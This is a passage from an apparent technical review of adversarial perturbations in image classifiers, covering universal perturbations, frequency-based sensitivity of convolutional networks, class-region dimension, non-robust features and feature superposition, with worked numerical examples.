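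The method also finds only the most amplified direction at each layer, so it does not show how many directions the classifier is sensitive to. The second or the hundredth might be nearly as effective. The patterns look like dense arrangements of edges, which hints at the features involved, and they resemble images that other researchers had computed to excite edge detectors in GoogLeNet. Khrulkov and Oseledets propose that the perturbations drown out the real edges in a picture, which the early layers of most image networks detect.

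### Waves in convolutional networks

Tsuzuku and Sato use mathematics to predict what the most amplified directions in a convolutional network should look like. They start from the fact that a convolutional layer computes the same weighted sum at every position in the picture. If the input is a pattern of stripes that repeats every eight pixels, the output is a weighted sum of shifted copies of that pattern. Adding shifted copies of a wave gives another wave with the same spacing, so the layer can strengthen, weaken or shift the stripes, but it cannot change their spacing.

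The layer's singular vectors are therefore waves of a single frequency, known as Fourier basis functions, apart from the mix of colours. Tsuzuku and Sato prove that the same holds for a stack of such layers, even with normalisation or connections that skip layers. Layers that shrink the picture mix a few frequencies. The proofs assume that the picture wraps round at its edges and that the network has no nonlinear steps, so they only suggest which directions a real network might be sensitive to.

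The researchers then added one wave at a time to real pictures. On CIFAR-10, with an L-infinity norm of 10 out of 255, the best wave for each of four convolutional networks had a fooling rate of 51% to 82%, compared with 5% to 8% for random noise of the same size. On CIFAR-100, the rates were 72% to 96%, compared with 13% to 26%. For ImageNet, they chose a single wave for four networks together. It changed 35% to 50% of labels, compared with 8% to 12% for random noise and 46% to 65% for the most effective of the ready-made perturbations from 2016. Changing a single pixel, even by the full range of brightness, had almost no effect.

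Two results suggest that this weakness comes more from the design of the networks than from what they have learned about particular objects. Networks without convolutions, in which every unit takes input from the whole picture, had no such weak frequencies on most of the datasets. The 2016 perturbations, made by an entirely different method, are strong in roughly the same low and middle frequencies that disturb the ImageNet networks. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, however, the best wave changed fewer than 1% of labels for three of the four convolutional networks.

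Tsuzuku and Sato also come closest to counting the directions. They found hundreds of waves that disturb networks regardless of the input, each with a different frequency and so perpendicular to the others. A picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 1,024 frequencies, so at this size the sensitive ones are not a tiny minority.

However, perpendicular perturbations can all work through the same direction, as the two half-perturbations of the linear model did. If 300 perpendicular waves all relied on one direction, their overlaps with it could average about 1/√300, or 0.06, which is still enough for a perturbation of length 2,000 to cross a typical boundary in CaffeNet. By this rough estimate, which is not from the study, the number of effective waves does not by itself determine how many directions the output depends on. The theory of linear layers does support a large number of directions, because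 in it every frequency is amplified separately.

Even if there are hundreds of directions, each is a wave whose frequency can be specified with just two numbers, and neighbouring frequencies have similar effects because the filters are small. A list of frequencies the classifier is sensitive to is much easier to handle than hundreds of unrelated patterns, so the tractability claim might hold here even though a strict version of the low-dimension claim does not.

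### General conditions for low-dimensional perturbations

Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2022), in *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, criticise the 2017 theorems on two grounds. First, the curvature conditions refer to the closest boundary point for each input, which is hard to find in practice, so it is hard to check whether a real network satisfies them. Second, the theorems guarantee a perturbation only within a subspace aligned with the model's gradients for almost all inputs. The second objection fits the flat theorem better than the curved one, which assumes nothing about the normals but requires curvature for almost every picture. The LeNet experiment illustrates the first objection because it measured average curvature, and a good average does not ensure that the condition holds for individual pictures.

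Their own theory uses quantities that are easier to estimate. For a two-class classifier, let f(x) be a score that is positive for one class and negative for the other. The gradient of f at x points in the direction in which the score rises fastest. Dividing the score by the gradient's length gives the margin, an estimate of the distance to the boundary. A subspace V is "adversarially viable" if, for at least 1 − δ of the inputs, the part of the unit gradient inside V has a length of at least α. If the gradient changes smoothly enough and is too weak for only a share γ of inputs, then perturbations of length ε in V can succeed on at least the share of inputs with a margin below αε/2, minus δ and γ.

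Such a subspace exists if the gradients for different inputs resemble one another. If the k most common directions account for 90% of the total variance of the unit gradients, the theory implies that, for at least 87% of inputs, the unit gradient's projection onto the subspace they span has length at least one half. Perturbations four times as long as the margin are then enough to fool the classifier on those inputs, if the smoothness condition holds. In simulations and in a test on handwritten 0s and 8s, the first direction stood out clearly from the rest, and the fooling rate along it rose quickly with the length of the perturbation. A single dominant direction is not surprising with only two classes, since a linear classifier would have just one.

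The theory allows each input its own perturbation within V. All inputs must share one pattern only when V has a single dimension, and even then the sign may vary. This matters for the low-dimension claim because even random subspaces contain input-specific perturbations. In an input space of about 150,000 dimensions, the projection of a boundary's normal onto a random 100-dimensional subspace has, on average, 2.6% of the normal's length. The best perturbation of length 2,000 within that subspace therefore moves a picture about 52 units towards its boundary. The typical distance to the boundary in CaffeNet is 50. If the boundaries were flat, 100 random directions would be enough to change the labels of about half the pictures, as long as each picture could have its own combination of them. To show that 100 particular directions matter, an experiment has to use the same combination for many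 pictures, or use random combinations, as the CaffeNet test did.

In an extreme case, even a single random vector is a universal perturbation. Suppose the members of a class are evenly distributed in a ball of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions. Dohmatob and colleagues prove that a shift of length 0.1 in any direction moves at least 98% of them outside the ball. In so many dimensions, nearly all of a ball's volume lies just beneath its surface, and the surface curves in every direction, so even a sideways move takes most points outside. Universal perturbations therefore exist in this case even though no direction is more important than any other.

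Real networks differ from this ball. On CaffeNet, the optimised vector changed far more labels than random vectors of the same length, and random cross-sections of the decision boundary were nearly flat. The ball example still shows that the comparison with random directions is necessary, because a fooling rate of 85% or even 98% is by itself compatible with any number of sensitive directions.

### Newer measurements inside pictures and layers

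In April 2026, Liu, Shi and colleagues argued in *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* that adversarial perturbations have an inherently low-rank structure. Their proof concerns one input at a time. A classifier with C classes has C scores, and the Jacobian of these scores has one row per class. If we treat the network as linear near a given image, the smallest perturbation that lifts a rival class above the correct one is proportional to the difference between two of these rows. It therefore lies in a subspace of at most C dimensions, which for ImageNet means at most 1,000 of about 150,000 input dimensions.

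However, each picture has its own Jacobian, and the proof allows the subspaces of different pictures to point in entirely different directions and together fill the whole input space. Shared directions therefore depend on some further property of networks, and the stacked Jacobians of Khrulkov and Oseledets bear on that more directly.

The accompanying experiments use "rank" in another sense. Liu and colleagues treat each perturbation as a grid of numbers, with the rows and columns of the picture, and calculate the grid's singular values. For 1,000 ImageNet pictures, about 70% of the relative changes in singular values were close to zero. When they rebuilt perturbations from the largest 20% of the singular values, the median L2 norm needed for success rose only from 2.27 to 2.44. Each perturbation is evidently a simple pattern, but simple patterns can together span many dimensions. For example,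 a single bright horizontal line on a dark background has rank one as a grid, wherever the line is. In a picture with 224 rows, the line can take 224 positions, and the resulting pictures are all perpendicular to one another as input vectors. These results therefore leave open whether different inputs share their sensitive directions.

*On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Callies and colleagues, July 2026) examined three models that take a picture and a question and answer in words. It decomposed the models' weight matrices, which carry activations from one step to the next, into singular directions. A matrix stretches activations along its strongest directions and nearly erases them along its weakest. Outside the attention layers, between 12% and 28% of the matrices in each model shrank activations along at least one direction to less than a thousandth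 of their original size.

The researchers then computed a separate perturbation for each of 100 pictures, designed only to make the internal activations differ from the originals. In several layers, the perturbed activations moved towards the ten weakest directions of the next matrix, while their alignment with the ten strongest stayed the same or fell. The attention layers did not show this pattern. In one model, perturbations designed to push activations towards the weakest directions spoiled the descriptions of pictures much more than perturbations designed to push them towards the strongest.

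This and the Jacobian account, in which the effective perturbation is the one that the network amplifies most, can both be true, although they seem opposed. The Jacobian describes the size of a change, while the alignment measure describes where the activations end up. For example, if a matrix multiplies the first of two activations by 5 and the second by 0.001, the activations (10, 0) produce the output (50, 0). If a perturbation turns them into (0, 10), the output becomes (0, 0.01). The new activations lie entirely along the weakest direction, but the output has changed by about 50 because the perturbation also removed everything along the strongest direction.

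A weight matrix is the same for every input, so a common drift towards its weakest directions would be an effect shared by otherwise different perturbations. It would also be a way for the classifier to fail by losing information, which need not involve any particular wrong feature. But Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues report how alignment changes with the ten strongest and ten weakest directions out of thousands, which does not show how many directions the perturbations use in total.

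### How much of input space a class accepts

The result that seems hardest to reconcile with a small number of directions comes from *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026). They ask how large the set of images is to which a network assigns a given class with a probability above 0.9, including images that no person would recognise.

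To sample this set, they start from a picture whose colour values are random numbers between 0 and 1. They repeatedly adjust the picture in the direction that most increases the class's probability, keeping all values within that range, and stop once the probability passes 0.9. For CIFAR-10 they used up to a million samples.

They measure the dimension of the samples in two ways. The first is the participation ratio, (Σλ)²/Σλ², where the λ are the variances of the samples along their principal directions. Three equal variances give a ratio of 3, while variances of 4, 1 and 1 give 36/18, or 2, because one direction dominates.

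The second measure uses only the distances from each sample to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. In a set of d dimensions, the second distance is more than t times the first with probability 1/t^d. For t = 1.1, this probability is 91% on a line, 15% in 20 dimensions and practically zero in 500. The researchers fit d to the observed ratios. An accurate estimate for high-dimensional sets would require impossibly many samples, so for those sets the result is a lower bound.

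For a standard network that classifies 95% of CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly, the typical values per class were:

| Measure | Images the network accepts | Natural images |
|---|---|---|
| Participation ratio | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| Nearest neighbours | at least 500 | about 20 |

By the first measure, the accepted images vary along nearly all 3,072 dimensions of the input space. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the participation ratio was over 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for natural images. CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, gave similar figures whether the caption was "a photo of a bedroom" or a string of random letters.

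The sampling method strongly influences these numbers. Each search starts from noise, which varies equally in all directions, and if the search ends after a short distance, the samples keep almost all of that variation. A million samples of unmodified noise would have a measured participation ratio of about 3,063 for CIFAR-10 and 131,000 for ImageNet. The second figure is well below 150,528 because a million samples are too few for so many dimensions. These values are not from the study, but they nearly match the reported ones. For a standard network, then, the participation ratio mainly shows that almost any noise image is close to one the network confidently classifies as "cat". That is remarkable, but the gap between 3,060 and 3,072 gives no information about the network.

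Salvatore and colleagues argue that large class regions are the reason adversarial examples exist. They model a class as an ellipsoid with d dimensions in an input space with D, and calculate the expected squared distance from a random point to it as approximately

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The number 6 appears because two random numbers between 0 and 1 have an average squared difference of 1/6. Along the D − d directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent, nothing can reduce this difference. Along the other d directions it disappears if the ellipsoid is big enough. With D = 3,072, the first term is 509 for d = 20 and only 2 for d = 3,060.

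In their simulations, the total squared distance fell from about 500 for low-dimensional ellipsoids to about 50 for full-dimensional ones. A perturbation within the usual limit for CIFAR-10, 8/255 for each colour value, has a squared length of at most about 3. The model explains why a region with more dimensions is closer, but even a full-dimensional ellipsoid of this size is too far away for a typical adversarial perturbation to reach.

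The evidence from real networks is stronger. Salvatore and colleagues compared 18 CIFAR-10 classifiers that differed in robust accuracy, the share of pictures a network still classifies correctly when an attacker may choose any perturbation within the limit. Networks with higher robust accuracy had class regions of lower dimension by both measures, and the searches from noise had to travel further to reach them, with the squared distance rising from near zero to about 600. Even the most robust networks had a participation ratio of about 250, far above the 10 of natural images. A few samples from their smallest regions were recognisable as horses, dogs or deer.

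The relationship is a correlation, and the dimension does not fall in proportion as robustness rises. One network had a robust accuracy of 43%, against 0% for the standard network, but the participation ratios of its classes still ranged from about 1,400 to 3,000. *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (2022), an earlier study, found the opposite trend. It estimated dimension by searching for confident images within random slices of input space. A random line through a room will usually miss a wire but hit a wall-sized sheet, so the smallest slice that reliably meets a region indicates the region's dimension. By this measure, well-performing, robust models had class regions of higher dimension than worse models did. The two studies define dimension differently, so both results may be correct, but it would be unsafe to treat "the dimension of a class" as a single well-defined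 property of a network.

### Large regions with few sensitive directions

The linear model shows that a classifier can have a huge class region and be sensitive to only one direction. With 10,000 inputs, the model answers "yes" whenever the weighted sum is positive. The "yes" region is half of the input space and has all 10,000 dimensions. It is this large because a point can move any distance along the 9,999 directions perpendicular to the weights without changing the score.

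The same reasoning applies to nonlinear networks. If the output depended on only s directions in a D-dimensional input space, each class region would extend freely along the other D − s. The claim that a classifier is sensitive to few directions therefore predicts class regions with very many dimensions. The near-flat cross-sections along random directions in CaffeNet and LeNet are consistent with this prediction, since an image can move a long way in most directions before its label changes.

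The inference does not work in reverse, because the accepted set can have full dimension even when the classifier is sensitive to every direction. For example, a ball in 3,072 dimensions has full dimension, and a classifier that tests whether a point lies inside it depends equally on every direction. One would expect a participation ratio of 3,060 from a network with one sensitive direction, and also from a network with thousands. The measurements of normals, curvature and Jacobians are evidence about the low-dimension claim, because they concern the changes that alter the network's answer on natural pictures.

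If every picture is close to a region of some other class, small input-specific perturbations will exist, but the shortest one could point in a different direction for each picture. This closeness therefore doesn't explain universality, which requires many pictures to share directions that change their class. The curvature of the decision boundary and the structure of convolutions are better candidates.

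The size of class regions matters more for the tractability claim. Someone who knew every direction that disturbs a network on photographs still could not tell which of the countless noise-like images it would confidently classify as a cat. The comparison of the 18 networks also suggests that being sensitive to only a few directions may not be desirable. A robust network has to respond to changes that a standard network ignores in order to reject noise that the standard network accepts, so its output probably depends on more directions.

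## Whether the perturbations carry class features

A classifier may be sensitive to a direction in input space because the direction matches a pattern that the network has learned to associate with a class, such as a texture common in pictures of frogs, or because of an accident of that network's weights. The sensitivity alone does not show which explanation is right. Networks trained on similar pictures would probably share learned patterns, but there would be no reason to expect the same accident in two networks.

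### Patterns that are useful but fragile

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that perturbations alter learned patterns. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input x into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero. It is robustly useful if the average stays above zero even when an adversary changes each input, within a permitted limit, to make y·f(x) as low as possible. A non-robust feature is useful on ordinary inputs, but the adversary can push its average below zero.

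The linear model with 10,000 inputs has such a feature. Suppose the correct label is always the sign of the score, and let f be the score divided by its standard deviation of 100. The average of y·f(x) is then about 0.8. Changing each input by 0.03 in the worst direction lowers this average by 3, to −2.2. A feature that depends on only one input value can change by only 0.03, so an average of 0.8 would fall only to 0.77. Standard training rewards a network for using any useful feature, even if small input changes can make it unreliable.

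To test whether real networks rely on non-robust features, Ilyas and colleagues took each training picture, chose a new class at random, and computed a small input-specific perturbation that made a standard network assign the picture to that class. They gave the perturbed picture the new label, so a picture labelled "ship" might still look like a dog to people. They then trained a new network on these pictures. On ordinary test pictures, it got 63.3% right for CIFAR-10, where guessing would give 10%, and 87.9% for a reduced version of ImageNet. Networks trained on the original pictures got 95.3% and 96.6%. Apart from slight traces of robust features, only the perturbations connected the training pictures to their new labels, so the perturbations must have contained patterns that also occur in real pictures of those classes.

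In a harder version, the new label depended on the old one, so every dog might be labelled "horse". A network that relied on the visible content of these pictures would call real dogs horses. Accuracy was still 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the reduced ImageNet. When Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on pictures relabelled this way, the original network's perturbations most often fooled the designs that learned the most. They concluded that perturbations can transfer across models because the models use similar non-robust features.

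Some perturbations don't seem to carry class features. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the relabelling experiment on CIFAR-10 and got accuracies of 62.0% with random labels and 33.4% with fixed ones. They then designed perturbations, which they call adversarial bugs, to fool one network but not copies of it trained from different random starting points. Networks trained on these reached only 11.3% and 7.8%, about the same as guessing. Small crops, rotations and colour changes restored the original label in 86% of cases, compared with under 5% for ordinary perturbations. Superposition, the storage of more features than a layer has dimensions, might account for some adversarial bugs.

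In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) question how meaningful the useful patterns are, since even a meaningless mark helps classification if it appears on the training pictures of one class. To test whether non-robust features are useful more generally, they made pictures containing only those features from a standard network, trained new networks on them in several ways, and measured how well a linear classifier could identify the classes from what each network had learned. On Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, networks trained with labels reached 65% of the accuracy achieved with natural pictures. The figure was 7% for contrastive learning, in which a network learns without labels to match altered versions of the same picture, and 14% for diffusion models, which learn to remove noise. For robust features, the figures under these two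 methods were 78% and 86%. The gap was smaller on CIFAR-10, where the figure for non-robust features under contrastive learning was 43%. The shared-feature claim may therefore hold mainly among networks trained in similar ways.

### Readable patterns in universal perturbations

All of these experiments used input-specific perturbations. Park, Wei and colleagues extended the experiments to universal perturbations in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*. They mostly used ResNet-18, a convolutional network, and ImageNet pictures sorted into ten broad classes such as "bird", "feline", "truck" and "fungus". All the perturbations were targeted, and the same optimisation method produced the universal and the input-specific ones. The main L2 limit was 6 for colour values from 0 to 1, which equals 1,530 on the 0-to-255 scale used in the 2016 study.

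Input-specific perturbations look like noise even when magnified, but Park and colleagues could make out birds, mushrooms, the heads of dogs and cats, and the outlines of cars and trucks in the universal ones. The universal perturbations for a network trained on finer labels had patterns typical of particular birds, including the outline of a chicken and the neck of an ostrich.

To test whether these shapes caused the effect, they cut 64 random patches of 80 by 80 pixels from a perturbation and measured the attack success rate of each patch alone. The most successful patches were those that most resembled the target class. Differences in strength don't explain this result, because the researchers had scaled all patches of the L2 perturbations to the same norm. However, they judged the resemblance by eye, knowing the target class.

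The parts of the perturbation that people can recognise do not fully explain its effect, because the less readable areas also contributed. Under an L-infinity limit, some patches had almost no effect alone, but replacing them with copies of the most successful patches lowered the success rate of the whole perturbation.

The researchers also shifted each perturbation across the picture, wrapping whatever left one edge around to the opposite edge. After a shift of more than eight pixels, universal perturbations still often produced the target class, while input-specific ones did so only at the chance rate of 10%, even on the picture they were made for. This is weaker evidence for class features than the patches are, because any universal perturbation of a convolutional network should tolerate shifts, whatever it contains.

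A network trained to resist perturbations did not react to the universal patterns of a standard network, even when Park and colleagues amplified them. A faint bird's head can therefore be a non-robust feature, so people can recognize some fragile patterns.

### How much a new network can learn from them

Park and colleagues repeated the relabelling experiment with universal perturbations and found that a new network learned less from them than from input-specific ones. This was true even though universal perturbations can look like birds, while input-specific ones look like noise. The network got 23.2% of ordinary test pictures right after training on universal perturbations, compared with 74.5% after training on input-specific ones. Under an L-infinity limit the figures were 26.5% and 78.7%, and on CIFAR-10 they were 23.3% and 64.3%.

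Accuracies this close to 10% could come from traces of robust features, because a small perturbation can slightly strengthen a robust feature without reversing it. When the researchers used fixed new labels, so that robust features pointed to the wrong class, accuracy under the L-infinity limit fell from 26.5% to 19.1%. The perturbations therefore carry some signal from non-robust features, but not much.

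Another possible explanation is that the new network learned to detect the exact pattern instead of anything the pattern shares with real birds. The researchers reused each universal perturbation on a whole batch of pictures, which would make the exact pattern easier to learn. But increasing the number of distinct perturbations raised accuracy only slightly, and making them look more varied also had little effect.

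They then varied the number of pictures that a single perturbation had to work on:

| Pictures per perturbation | Test accuracy after training | Percentage points above guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.5% | 64.5 |
| 2 | 57.1% | 47.1 |
| 4 | 61.3% | 51.3 |
| 8 | 57.4% | 47.4 |
| 16 | 34.3% | 24.3 |
| 32 | 21.8% | 11.8 |
| 256 | 19.1% | 9.1 |

Most of the predictive signal is gone by 32 pictures, but the patterns don't become clearly recognisable until about 64. The patterns therefore do not simply become readable as the signal disappears.

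Having to divide its permitted strength between two pictures does not seem to explain why a shared perturbation is harder to learn from than an input-specific one. Training on input-specific perturbations of half the strength gave 76.6% accuracy, far above the 57.1% for perturbations shared by two pictures. Similarity between the pictures did not help much either. Perturbations that had to work only on pictures of one class, such as dogs, gave 23.9%, and those for a single subclass, such as terriers, gave 27.1%. Park and colleagues suggest that a shared perturbation has to interact with different non-robust features in each picture.

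In a two-class linear model, the best perturbation towards a given class is the same for every picture, so the number of pictures would make no difference. The steep decline suggests that real networks differ from that model in a way that matters for prediction. Much of what they use to classify can be reached only by perturbations fitted to individual pictures.

This limits what an investigator can learn from universal perturbations. The faint bird's head does show that the network responds to such shapes. But the most universal and readable perturbations carry only a small part of the predictive signal the network uses, and the rest is in patterns that look like noise.

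Universal perturbations also transferred less well across models than input-specific ones. Park and colleagues tested both kinds on a second ResNet-18, trained from a different random starting point, and on VGG-16. For every target class, input-specific perturbations produced the chosen label more often on both networks. The comparison counted only perturbed pictures that had fooled the original network, so the gap isn't explained by universal perturbations fooling that network less often. Crawford and colleagues treat transfer between copies of a network as a sign that a perturbation uses features of the data. By that standard, universal perturbations use those features less than input-specific ones do.

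### When the picture acts like noise

Zhang and colleagues measured how much the picture and the perturbation each contribute to a network's output. They gave the network the picture alone, the perturbation alone and the two combined, and recorded the scores for all 1,000 classes each time. They then correlated the combined scores with the scores for each part.

The first test of the measure used 1,000 pairs of superimposed photographs. In 445 pairs, the network gave the combination the same label as one of the two photographs, and that photograph had the higher correlation in 96% of those cases.

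With a universal perturbation aimed at "sea lion" on VGG-19, the combined scores correlated strongly with the perturbation's scores and hardly at all with the picture's. Random noise with a standard deviation of a tenth of the colour range left the picture's correlation at 0.91. Zhang and colleagues therefore regard the picture as background noise. An untargeted universal perturbation also dominated the picture, but less strongly. With input-specific perturbations, by contrast, the combined scores still resembled the picture's scores and bore little resemblance to the perturbation's.

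If pictures are only background, the choice of pictures used to compute a targeted universal perturbation should matter little. Photographs from three other collections worked almost as well as ImageNet's own. White pictures and random noise worked less well, so the kind of background does matter.

A high correlation shows that the network treats the pattern as strong evidence of a sea lion. The relabelling experiment tests whether the pattern would also help to recognise real sea lions, which the correlation does not show. A pattern can dominate the output and still have little predictive value, as an artificial mark added to the training pictures would.

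### Directions that the network needs

Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, investigated whether networks depend on the directions in which they are vulnerable. They used the curved directions from the 2017 study by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, but computed them separately for each class. Moving a picture along one of these directions changed the score of the corresponding class in much the same way, whatever the picture showed. For instance, adding a mild diamond pattern to a picture of a deer made the network classify it as a frog.

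Subtracting a pattern usually had the same effect as adding it. Jetley and colleagues suggest that networks learn to ignore the sign of a contrast because a black bird and a white bird against a blue sky are both birds. This would help explain why a universal perturbation pushes so few pictures deeper into their own regions and why it produces a few dominant labels.

They then ran the removal test missing from the 2016 experiment on CaffeNet. They kept only the part of each picture that lay in a chosen subspace and checked whether the network could still classify it. In many cases, a relatively small number of the most curved directions per class preserved most of the accuracy, while the same number of the flattest directions did not. Several kinds of adversarial perturbation, including the universal ones of 2016, lay largely in the subspaces that the networks needed to classify pictures.

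The removal test is less conclusive than it looks because the subspaces in which perturbations worked best also contained more of the image itself, at least for the small images on which Jetley and colleagues measured this. Removing those directions takes away much of what a person would need to recognise the object, so almost any classifier would do worse. If the network still classifies images correctly when only a few directions are kept, that is better evidence that it relies on them.

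Jetley and colleagues also show that discarding directions is a poor defence. They shrank ImageNet pictures from 227 to 100 pixels a side and enlarged them again, which discards the directions that carry fine detail. The accuracy of AlexNet, an early convolutional network, fell from 57.8% to 48.1%. Input-specific perturbations computed for the original network changed 42% of labels instead of all of them. When the perturbations were made ten times stronger, they were still hard to see and changed 88% of labels.

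### Strong patterns with little predictive signal

Park, Zhang and Jetley, each with colleagues, report that universal perturbations contain something the network uses as evidence for a class, and that its effect depends little on the image. This supports the part of the shared-feature claim that concerns inputs. The three groups disagree more about what the patterns mean and how much of classification they account for.

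Jetley and colleagues, who derived their patterns from the average curvature of the decision boundary, saw no clear connection between the patterns and the classes. Park and colleagues optimised their patterns for a target class and recognised birds and mushrooms in them. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) argue in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* that non-robust features can be entangled with meaningful, robust ones, so patterns may be more interpretable than they look.

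The 23.2% is also compatible with the conclusion that networks classify with the same directions that make them vulnerable. Jetley and colleagues found that input-specific perturbations together span a subspace of many directions that is enough for classification. A universal perturbation is only one vector in input space, and a network can depend on the whole subspace even if any one vector in it carries little of the signal.

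The sharpest disagreement is about input-specific perturbations. Zhang and colleagues describe them as behaving like noise, yet new networks learn far more from them than from universal ones. Both results can be correct, because a pattern too faint to matter in one perturbation can stand out when thousands are combined. Suppose 10,000 perturbations of length 1 each contain the same pattern at 5% of their length, and the remainders are unrelated. In their sum, the shared pattern has length 500, while the remainders mostly cancel, leaving a length of about 100. A network trained on all 10,000 could learn the pattern, although it would be nearly invisible in any one of them. These numbers are hypothetical, but *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) proposes a related explanation, attributing the success of the relabelling experiment to features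 in input-specific perturbations that people can identify.

### Newer vision models

No 2025 or 2026 study appears to have repeated the relabelling experiment with universal perturbations on newer vision models, or disputed the drop from 74.5% to 23.2%. Crawford and colleagues used only input-specific perturbations and ResNets.

Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, studied the image encoders of CLIP models, which many systems that answer questions about pictures use as their visual component. They found single perturbations that disrupted encoders and complete systems not used to compute them, on different datasets and tasks. Transfer improved as they drew on a larger pool of encoders, up to 64. The weak transfer that Park and colleagues found may therefore be typical only of perturbations computed for one network. Huang and colleagues did not measure how much a new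 network could learn from these perturbations, so the patterns that work on many models could contain even less predictive signal.

*Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy, 2025) compared one network trained with labels to seven trained without them. Universal perturbations cut the ImageNet accuracy of the network trained with labels by 50%. Of the other seven, MoCoV3 was the most resistant, with a 38% drop, while SwAV lost as much as the network trained with labels. Training without labels evidently does not remove the vulnerability, even though Li and colleagues found that non-robust features from training with labels were of little use to methods that learn without them. Networks trained without labels may have non-robust features of their own.

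## Interference between features packed into too few dimensions

Even if perturbations act on features that a network has learned, it is unclear why the network detects those features so unreliably. One possible reason is that a layer has to represent far more features than it has dimensions. The features would then share dimensions, so a change in one would affect how the network detects others. This would also mean that a network can use many features in few dimensions, whereas the low-dimension claim tends to conflate having few dimensions with having few features.

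### Two features in one dimension

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) gives a minimal example of superposition. Two features are each present (1) or absent (0), and a layer has a single activation, h. The layer can store both features by setting h to the first minus the second. A later layer reads a positive h as the first feature and a negative h as the second. This fails only when both features are present, because they cancel out and h is zero. If each is present 5% of the time, independently of the other, that happens on one input in 400. Sharing a dimension therefore causes few errors as long as the features are rarely active together.

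In a larger layer, each feature has its own direction in activation space, but the directions cannot all be perpendicular if there are more features than dimensions. Reading one feature then also picks up part of every other active feature whose direction overlaps with its own. This is called interference. For 100 directions of length 1 in 20 dimensions, a bound that Shi and colleagues review implies a typical overlap (root mean square) of at least 0.2.

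Natural inputs activate few features at once, so the interference usually stays small and the network can learn to filter it out. But an attacker can change many features together. Suppose a feature overlaps by 0.2, positively or negatively, with each of 99 others. Changing each of the others by 0.05, with signs chosen so that the effects add up, shifts the reading of the first feature by 0.99, about as much as switching it fully on.

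### The best perturbation in a linear bottleneck

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2026, first released October 2025), Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues built a classifier small enough for them to calculate these effects exactly. Its input has one group of numbers for each class. The numbers are between 0 and 1, and many are zero. The correct class is the one whose group has the largest sum. The network multiplies the input x by a matrix W_e to get m activations, h = W_e x, where m is smaller than the number of classes. It then gives each class c the score z_c = w_c·h, where w_c is that class's direction in activation space, and chooses the class with the highest score. Despite the bottleneck, the trained networks were more than 95% accurate.

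A simple rule determines the correct class, so the researchers could recompute it after a perturbation. They counted an attack as successful only if the network's answer changed and the correct class stayed the same. With photographs, researchers have to assume that the perturbation didn't change the correct class.

To turn class j into class k, an attacker has to raise the difference z_k − z_j, which equals (w_k − w_j)·W_e x. Adding a perturbation δ to the input changes this difference by (w_k − w_j)·W_e δ. We can rewrite the change as the inner product of δ with the vector W_eᵀ(w_k − w_j), where W_eᵀ is W_e with its rows and columns swapped. Among all vectors δ of a given length, the one parallel to this vector gives the largest inner product. The best perturbation is therefore

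δ ∝ W_eᵀ(w_k − w_j),

which the study calls Proposition 1. As with any linear classifier, the input x does not appear in it, so one perturbation is the best choice for every input that an attacker wants to move from class j to class k.

In the trained networks, W_e maps the numbers in a class's group into the activations along nearly the same direction that the network uses to read that class. The best attack therefore changes the numbers of any class c in proportion to w_c·(w_k − w_j). If all the class directions were perpendicular, this product would be zero for every class except j and k. The attack changes a third class's numbers only because of interference, meaning that the third class's direction overlaps with that of j or k.

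### Four classes in two dimensions

Suppose a network has four classes with one input number each, and their directions in a two-dimensional activation space are (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). The scores are z1 = x1 − x3, z2 = x2 − x4, z3 = −z1 and z4 = −z2. The input (1, 0.5, 0, 0.2) belongs to class 1 because its first number is the largest. The network classifies it correctly, since z1 = 1 is the highest score and z2 = 0.3 is the next highest.

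The formula gives (−1, 1, 1, −1) as the direction for moving from class 1 to class 2. Adding 0.2 times this vector produces (0.8, 0.7, 0.2, 0). The first number is still the largest, so the correct answer is still class 1, but now z1 = 0.6 and z2 = 0.7, so the network chooses class 2. Changing only the first two numbers by 0.2 would have left z1 ahead, at 0.8 against 0.5. The attack works only because it also changes the third and fourth numbers, which should not affect the choice between classes 1 and 2.

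In a network with four dimensions, one per class, the best perturbation of the same length changes only the first two numbers, giving about (0.72, 0.78, 0, 0.2). This network also switches to class 2, but correctly, because the second number is now the largest. Neither perturbation depends on the input, so that property comes from linearity, while superposition explains why the network with fewer dimensions gives the wrong answer.

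The perturbation (−0.2, 0.2, 0.2, −0.2) reduces class 1's lead over class 2 by 0.8 on any input, so class 2 overtakes class 1 wherever that lead was smaller than 0.8. It also works against class 4, because it lowers that class's score by 0.4 and raises the scores of classes 2 and 3 by 0.4. It cannot change the label of inputs from class 2 or class 3. A vector that raises the second number and lowers the fourth affects more classes, because it pushes inputs from all three other classes towards class 2. The ImageNet perturbations similarly produced a few dominant labels.

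### Tests on small networks

Stevinson and colleagues attacked their trained networks with a standard method that follows the gradient in small steps to compute a perturbation for each input. They measured the cosine similarity (overlap after scaling to length 1) between each successful perturbation and the one the formula predicts. It averaged 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10, and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30, compared with 0 for random directions. If the departures from the prediction are unrelated, two attacks on different inputs of the same class pair would overlap by 0.85 or more, so these input-specific perturbations are nearly universal for that pair.

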